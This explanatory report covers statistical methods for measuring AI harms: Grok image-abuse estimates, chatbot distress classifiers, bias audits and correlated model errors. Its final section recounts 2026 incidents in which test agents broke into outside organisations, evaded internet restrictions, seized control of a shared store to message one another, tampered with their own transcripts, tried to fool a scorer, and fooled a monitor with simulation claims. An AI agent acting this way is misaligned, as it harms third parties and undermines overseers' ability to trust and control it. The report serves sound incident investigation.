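CCDH's share for women is approximate because it is based on The Independent's rounded figure of almost two million images. But three teams using different samples and classifiers got similar results for women, which is good evidence that the rate is roughly right. However, all three relied on AI to classify the images, and different AI models can make the same mistakes.

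CCDH's table has no margins of error, but for a random sample of this size, the 95 per cent interval is about 2.97 to 3.03 million for all sexualised images and about 19,000 to 28,000 for those of children. The second interval is proportionally much wider because it depends on only 101 images. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range. CCDH's definition also includes swimwear, so some of those images might not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

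Neither interval allows for classification errors, and a person's age is hard to judge from a picture. Gemini classified 2 per cent of the AI Forensics images as showing someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud examined that subset by hand and found only 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. Quoting the 2 per cent as the share of sexualised images of children would therefore exaggerate that share about thirteenfold. CCDH's share is still three times Bouchaud's 30 in 20,000, perhaps because CCDH sampled later dates or also counted sexual poses.

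The studies also can't show how many of the images were made without consent. SpaceDaily notes that CCDH did not say. Some users may have altered photos of themselves. Yet *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes all three million as non-consensual. Most of them may have been, but people who rely on the entry will think someone checked for consent.

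The number of people harmed is also unknown, since one person can appear in many images. On Mr. Deepfakes, a now-closed forum for fake sexual videos, 43,000 videos depicted 3,800 people. But publishing a picture of a recognisable person who didn't agree to it already harms that person. In this respect, a sample of public images is closer to evidence of actual harm than a sample of chatbot conversations.

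In early January the research organisation CIR collected 1,625 requests for abusive images. *Grok'd*, CIR's report, found that 72 per cent of them concerned women. Because the sample contains only abusive requests, it shows whom users targeted but not how common the abuse was. The Liberian survey of survivors has the same limitation.

### What changed when X restricted Grok

The timing of the images helps to identify their cause. The Independent dates the feature for altering photos to 29 December. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues found that interest rose sharply that day. Because the feature and the publicity came so close together, investigators can't easily separate their effects.

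On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later it said that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. Users' wishes are unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks, so the company's design choices probably determined much of the harm. That makes the harm systemic, even though individual users typed each request.

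X and xAI did not respond to the Times. Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children* reports that X publicly claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and said that limiting image editing to subscribers would help it hold abusers accountable. The restrictions did not at first apply to Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images, so a sample taken from X alone would have missed them. Months later, WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women, though researchers told it that new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

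By early December 2026, the main European investigations had not reached a decision. The European Commission opened its investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining how X used people's personal data. On 2 December, an EU ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent took effect, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

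The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January but decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom then announced its own tests of X and Grok, using accounts and devices it controlled. Such tests can show what a system will do on request, but not how often users make those requests. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found pornography accessible to accounts without age checks, and that X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it. That problem had little to do with the reports about Grok that started the case.

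### Conversation logs at OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike Grok's public images, most chatbot conversations are private, and usually only the company that runs the chatbot can search them all. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number OpenAI had that month.

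| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per user or per message. A person who mentions suicide once in hundreds of messages counts fully towards the share of users but barely affects the share of messages. A weekly rate also can't be converted directly into an annual one. If 0.15 per cent of users showed suicidal planning each week, the annual figure would be 0.15 per cent if they were the same people every week, but 7.8 per cent if they were different people each week.

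These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In a US government survey, 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023, so a widely used product will have many suicidal users whatever effect it has on them. To argue that ChatGPT caused harm, investigators would need to know how those users fared compared with similar people who did not use it.

A *classifier* is software that sorts items into categories, in this case conversations with and without signs of distress. As with the monitoring of family doctors, most of its alarms will be false if the harm is rare enough. Take an invented set of a million conversations, of which 0.05 per cent, or 500, are harmful. The classifier detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

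| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 450 |
| Harmless | 999,500 | about 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1,450 |

The company would report a rate of 0.145 per cent, almost three times the true one, and more than two thirds of the flagged conversations would be harmless. If the number of harmful conversations doubled to 1,000, the number flagged would rise by only 31 per cent, to about 1,900.

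An analyst who knows both error rates can calculate the true share of harmful conversations by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Here that gives (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05 per cent. But if the false-positive rate were actually 0.12 per cent, the result would be only 0.03 per cent. Checking 1,000 harmless conversations by hand would produce about one false alarm, far too few to tell which false-positive rate is correct.

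Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations works better. With a sample of 400, reviewers could estimate the share that are actually harmful, 31 per cent, to within about five percentage points. Finding the harmful conversations the classifier missed is much harder. In the example, it missed 50 among almost a million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 to find one.

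OpenAI acknowledged the problem and compared it to testing for a rare disease. It also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable. This agreement rate is useful for judging the replies, but it doesn't measure how accurately the software identified users in distress.

### Whether a conversation misled anyone

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included several researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer. They looked for *disempowerment*, in which a chatbot leads someone to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded belief that someone is persecuting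 them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends word for word.

The researchers first filtered out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and had a Claude model rate the rest for severity. They checked the ratings against labels that people had assigned. These were the estimated rates of severe potential for disempowerment:

| What the conversation might distort | Rate | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
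|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

All three rates are below 0.1 per cent, so a false-positive rate that would be negligible for a common problem could account for much of each. To rule this out, human reviewers would need to read many conversations that the model had rated severe, not just ordinary ones.

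The word "potential" matters because a user may read a bad answer and ignore it. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that somebody had acted on one, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and later regretted it. Such signs are much stronger evidence of harm, but they appear only when the user returns to the same conversation and mentions what happened, so what other users did is unknown.

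Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on distorted values or against their own values, but not when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A user who still believes the chatbot has no reason to complain, so favourable ratings can hide this harm, as they seem to have done with the OpenAI update that flattered users.

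The study also found that conversations with disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations that users chose to send feedback on, so it could partly reflect a change in who sent feedback.

### Who controls the conversations

A developer can choose the week, the categories and the severity threshold, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. But there are good reasons to restrict access, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Anthropic's system Clio is one compromise. In their paper on individual reporting, Dai and colleagues describe how it groups a batch of conversations by similarity and then has Claude label the groups. Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. It analyses all the conversations, whereas an individual report concerns one that somebody considered a problem, so the two methods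 find different things.

Outside researchers often have to work with conversations that users agreed to share. The public collection WildChat contains a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Researchers can use it to show that a failure occurs, but people who accept such an offer may differ greatly from the average user. Courts can sometimes force a company to hand over its records. In January 2026 an American judge upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million anonymised conversations to news publishers suing it over copyright, but few people harmed by a chatbot could afford such a lawsuit.

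Even complete logs leave out people who are affected but never use the system, such as the parents of a suicidal teenager or a woman whose former partner asked a chatbot how to find her. Researchers also can't learn whether anyone was injured unless they follow up with users after the conversations end.

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The random assignment therefore supports conclusions about the effect of a voice, but not about the effect of heavy use.

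### Errors hidden in an average

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that identified a person's sex from a photo. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and counted the errors separately by sex and skin colour.

| Company | Error rate for everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
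|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

A customer who knew only that Microsoft's software was right 94 per cent of the time would not have known that it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. The average also depends on who is in the photos. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of this set. If they had been a twentieth, and each group's error rate had stayed the same, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 3 per cent instead of 6.

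When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test after the results became public, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent at Microsoft and 17 per cent at IBM. The improvement shows that the errors were not an inevitable result of photographing dark skin. *Gender Shades* measured unequal accuracy well, but it did not isolate the cause, because it compared photos of different people and the photos also varied in age, expression and lighting.

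### Inputs that differ in one detail

In a *matched-input audit*, researchers give a system two inputs that differ only in the trait they want to study. Economists have long done this by sending employers identical job applications under different names. Such audits are much faster to run on an AI model, which can read thousands of applications in an afternoon.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. It accepts both versions of 400 and rejects both versions of 560. In the other 40 pairs, it accepts only the man's version 30 times and only the woman's ten times. The acceptance rates are close, at 43 per cent for men and 41 per cent for women, but chance alone would rarely produce this gap. The 960 pairs with equal outcomes give no information about the direction of any bias. If the model had no preference, the other 40 should split about evenly,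 and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about once in 450 audits.

Researchers also need to submit the same CV twice, because many language models give different answers to the same input. If the decision changes in 40 of 1,000 identical pairs, then 40 changes after swapping the names are not by themselves evidence of bias, but they are if most of them favour men.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. One version gave no social details, and the others described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, gay or rich, without changing the symptoms. Nine models answered questions about each version, giving more than 1.7 million answers in total.

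The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They suggested scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as rich. Since the symptoms were the same, the descriptions must have caused the differences.

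Social details are sometimes medically relevant, which could justify some of the differences. A homeless patient, for example, may have nowhere to recover and so need admitting to hospital. But this can't explain why a rich patient should need a scan more than a poor one with the same symptoms. The audit also involved no actual treatment. To establish injury, researchers would have to find hospitals where doctors followed such advice and compare what happened to their patients.

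Two hiring audits show how much a test's setting can affect its results. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names and work histories. The models generally gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. These differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Their models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent.

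The seemingly contradictory results for Black men can both be right, because the studies used different models, CVs and instructions. An audit establishes how a trait affects the results under the conditions tested. An employer checking its own system for discrimination should therefore test it with the instructions it actually uses and a sample of its real applications. A regulator could require this test, and would need the employer's cooperation to do it well.

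Tests that change only a name will miss bias that depends on how people write. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning the speaker's race. In a hypothetical trial with no other evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of the speakers of standard American English. Those models are old now, and no court would decide a case this way, but the experiment shows how a system can treat a group worse even when its records don't include anyone's race. An investigator who searched the records for race would not find this bias.

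### When several models fail the same person

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but that may not help if the second employer's software makes the same mistake. To measure this risk, researchers have to compare several models' decisions about each person, instead of calculating each model's error rate separately.

The next table is an invented example. Three employers use different models to screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each model wrongly rejects 100 of them.

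| How the errors overlap | Average error rate | Rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1 |
| Partly | 10% | 40 |
| Completely | 10% | 100 |

The average error rate is the same in every row, but the number of people whom every model fails, and who therefore have nowhere left to apply, differs a hundredfold. One measure of overlap divides that group's share of all people by the share expected if the models erred independently. In the second row, the expected share is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, and the actual share is 4 per cent, so the ratio is 40.

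A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the models share a fault, because some cases are hard for any model. If each model rejected 19 per cent of the half of applicants with confusing CVs and 1 per cent of the half with clear ones, its average rejection rate would still be 10 per cent. But models that erred independently within each half would reject between three and four people in common, rather than one. This is the same problem as in the example of lists of victims from the town and the hills, and researchers should address it in the same way, by comparing cases of similar difficulty.

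Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured overlaps in the errors of commercial systems for text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found people whom every available system misclassified. They call this *systemic failure*, though the overlap does not by itself establish a shared cause. When a company improved its system, the average error rate fell, but the gains went mostly to people whom another system already classified correctly. People whom every system had misclassified rarely benefited.

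More recently, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options per question, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

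Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their similarity measure, like kappa, counts only agreement beyond what would be expected by chance given the models' accuracy. Without that correction, two accurate models would look similar because both are usually right.

Shared training data could explain these results, and so could wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong on a question, two good models will both answer correctly and the researchers will record a shared error. As models improve, such questions account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. Researchers can check for wrong keys by having experts answer a sample of the questions on which the models agree with each other but not with the key.

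Shared errors also affect the methods described earlier. A company that uses a second model to check its first will miss the mistakes that both make. All three Grok studies could be wrong about the same images. A manual check of 100 images, like the one in Bouchaud's study, can detect only a large error.

Test questions can't show how many people have actually been turned away by several systems. To count them, employers would have to share their decisions about the same applicants, with names or some other way of matching them, because no employer has all of those decisions. The same problem applies to patients and borrowers who try several providers, since each provider records only its own refusal and has no reason to suspect there were others.

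## Developers' searches of past logs after an AI incident

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers searched their own records after OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had attacked another company during a cybersecurity test. In such a test, a developer asks an agent to break into a computer system set up for the purpose. Each attempt is called a *run* and produces a *transcript*, a record of the agent's actions and often its written reasoning.

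### How OpenAI traced an attack to its own agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

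OpenAI's technical report describes how the company discovered that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity linked to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Staff first connected the alert with Hugging Face the next day, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

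Earlier signs had appeared in a shared software store, where agents had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May. An internal team noticed the notes around 26 May. On 27 June another alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

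The July repairs addressed weaknesses staff had found in the store. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know then that the message board existed or why it mattered. Similarly, nobody at the Post Office connected the errors recorded in Horizon's logs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company failed to act on them.

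### What the other searches found and missed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A database built from victims' complaints would therefore have missed both break-ins.

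The search also missed a set of runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Infosecurity Magazine dates the incident's disclosure to 9 September.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

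Finding all four known incidents again is a useful check, but a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also has reason to doubt AI reviewers, because new software it tested for monitoring agents' reasoning missed one of the four incidents. The agent had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the software treated that as true. The large search did find that incident, which Anthropic already knew about, but it might have missed an unknown incident in which the agent was equally persuasive.

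Meta confirmed a similar breach in early August, after the news site The Information reported it, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to press coverage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

OpenAI was still reviewing other activity by its agents when outsiders found more of it. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* describes six groups of investigators who found that agents had exchanged messages on more than ten websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gives the number as at least 12. The sites included a teacher's chemistry site. These exchanges didn't amount to hacking. OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritising its review by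 the type and severity of the impact on others. This is a sensible way to find the worst cases first, but it leaves minor incidents until last, even when they recur often.

The breaches date from January to July, but the disclosures all came within about ten weeks. That timing reflects when companies looked, and isn't evidence that agents were attacking outsiders more often. In July, after the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. By October four developers had confirmed such breaches, and the harder question was whether the breaches had the same cause.

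### Looking for a common cause

The obvious candidate is Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The last row of the table is a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

| Organisation | Who supplied the test environment | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | Restricted, but agents got around the restrictions |
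| Anthropic (four incidents) | Irregular | Left open by mistake |
| Meta | Irregular | Left open by mistake |
| AISI | AISI | Open on purpose |

In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had behaved much as other companies' models had. Anthropic attributed its own cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Google's breach also happened in a test run by Irregular. The shared contractor is good evidence that the three companies' cases are connected. Confirming this would require Irregular's configuration records, which would show whether one faulty setup served several customers or separate mistakes had similar results.

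Irregular's involvement can't explain the other two cases, the Hugging Face attack and the AISI case. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own environment. The coverage that Willison quotes also links Irregular to incidents disclosed by OpenAI, but that must refer to other incidents or be a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes the AISI case from Anthropic's own because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

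Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended, which may help explain their attacks in a way that an open internet connection does not. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into by the prescribed method, and the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually working on one of these. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to the internet after failing to reach its fictional target. A faulty prompt in some of AISI's runs led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution.

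Blocked tasks therefore recur in cases unrelated to Irregular. But most of this evidence comes from runs that went wrong, and investigators would need to know how often agents with blocked tasks simply gave up. AISI also found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had written that it believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements. By then it thought the models had interpreted evidence selectively and pursued their tasks recklessly.

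The new explanation came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, which had kept writing about a simulation. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

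The same method cast doubt on an apparent improvement in newer models. In July, Anthropic had noted that only the newest of its three models stopped after identifying its target as real. It said this was consistent with newer models behaving better, though it wanted more tests. When researchers reran that model from various points in its transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck.

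### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

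OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample would be full of attackers, so it could not show what other agents on the board had done. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they attacked anyone. The two sets overlapped somewhat and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

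To check whether this collection was nearly complete, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The check didn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, though those seem to have been a small minority.

The investigators could not read all of this in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues checked what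 they could by hand, but say they had to defer to it substantially and can't rule out that it lied.

As with human coders, the definition affected the result. Software that applied a narrow definition found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50 per cent.

Some agents succeeded in falsifying entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect.

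The two reports emphasize different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents thought the site might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many already believed that their tasks were impossible. Each explanation may be right for different agents or different days. The motive affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would do little about agents trying to fool the scorer.

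OpenAI's report describes events from May to late July, while the outside investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify it. They also couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents, because that was outside the agreed scope.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted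 the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI's investigation began with an alert on 28 July about data leaving one of its test systems. Staff stopped the runs within an hour and then reviewed all 122 attempts at the same challenge, using software and expert readers. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

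AISI also counted the uneventful runs, so its results can be expressed as rates. The intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

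If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave, at least nine of the ten runs would come from Mythos 5 by chance about one time in 58. But the runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left in public. A single bad run could therefore lead to several others, so the true uncertainty is greater than the table suggests. The ten runs are also a better basis for a rate than the 19 actions, because most of those actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

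The rate applies only to this challenge, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic's first search found a very different rate, six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate in its larger search was far lower, seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, mainly because that search included so many transcripts from tasks unrelated to hacking. A more informative denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude had a hacking task and a live connection.

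The OpenAI attack shows the same effect. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. The higher percentage suggests that contact with other agents mattered, although agents looking for ways to cheat were also more likely to find the board.

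Repeated tests under the same conditions can compare models more fairly. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic based on its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the models acted only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated.

### What an outside investigator needs

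In 2025, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan proposed a framework for analysing agent incidents. It divides possible causes into system factors, such as training; contextual factors, such as the instructions and tools an agent receives; and cognitive factors, such as a misunderstanding of the task. The Hugging Face attack involved at least system and contextual factors. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and the test gave many agents impossible tasks. Claude's reasoning about simulations is an example of a cognitive factor.

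To distinguish these causes, the framework asks developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and tool details, and to give them to investigators on request. Developers should store the logs where the agents can't alter them. They also need to record the exact version of each model and keep it available for experiments. Anthropic could rerun its models, but Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model in the OpenAI attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it as a precaution.

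Version records would also help connect cases at different organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for one of Anthropic's incidents and 17 of AISI's 19 actions. Someone who classified the cases only by who ran the test would not see that the same model appeared in both organisations' cases.

Investigators also need a common way of counting incidents. Anthropic counts four runs against one company as one incident, AISI counts ten runs as one, and OpenAI counts an attack by 700 agents as one. The OECD's incident monitor has entered Anthropic's three July disclosures twice, as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* and as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. A standard report could give the number of runs, agents, actions and organisations affected, the model version, the supplier of the test and the total number of comparable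 runs.

METR says a full investigation, including finding out whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and can be extended. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information, so METR can look for a pattern at Anthropic in a way it could not at OpenAI.

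But each of these agreements is voluntary, and none gives METR the power to demand Irregular's records for all its customers. Existing reporting laws would not necessarily make those records available either. An August letter to Meta, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. A regulator with the power to compare companies could have asked every developer in July to search for the same signs over the same period, and could have learned about Meta's case without waiting for a journalist.

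Developers object, with good reason, that giving outsiders access to their logs would expose confidential information. Transcripts can contain stolen credentials, unrepaired security flaws, trade secrets and the names of victims. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. Confidentiality is a strong argument against publishing full logs, but a much weaker one against showing them to investigators bound to secrecy, as Anthropic has agreed to do with METR. Because outsiders can't check these investigators' work, it matters who pays them and who decides what they may publish.
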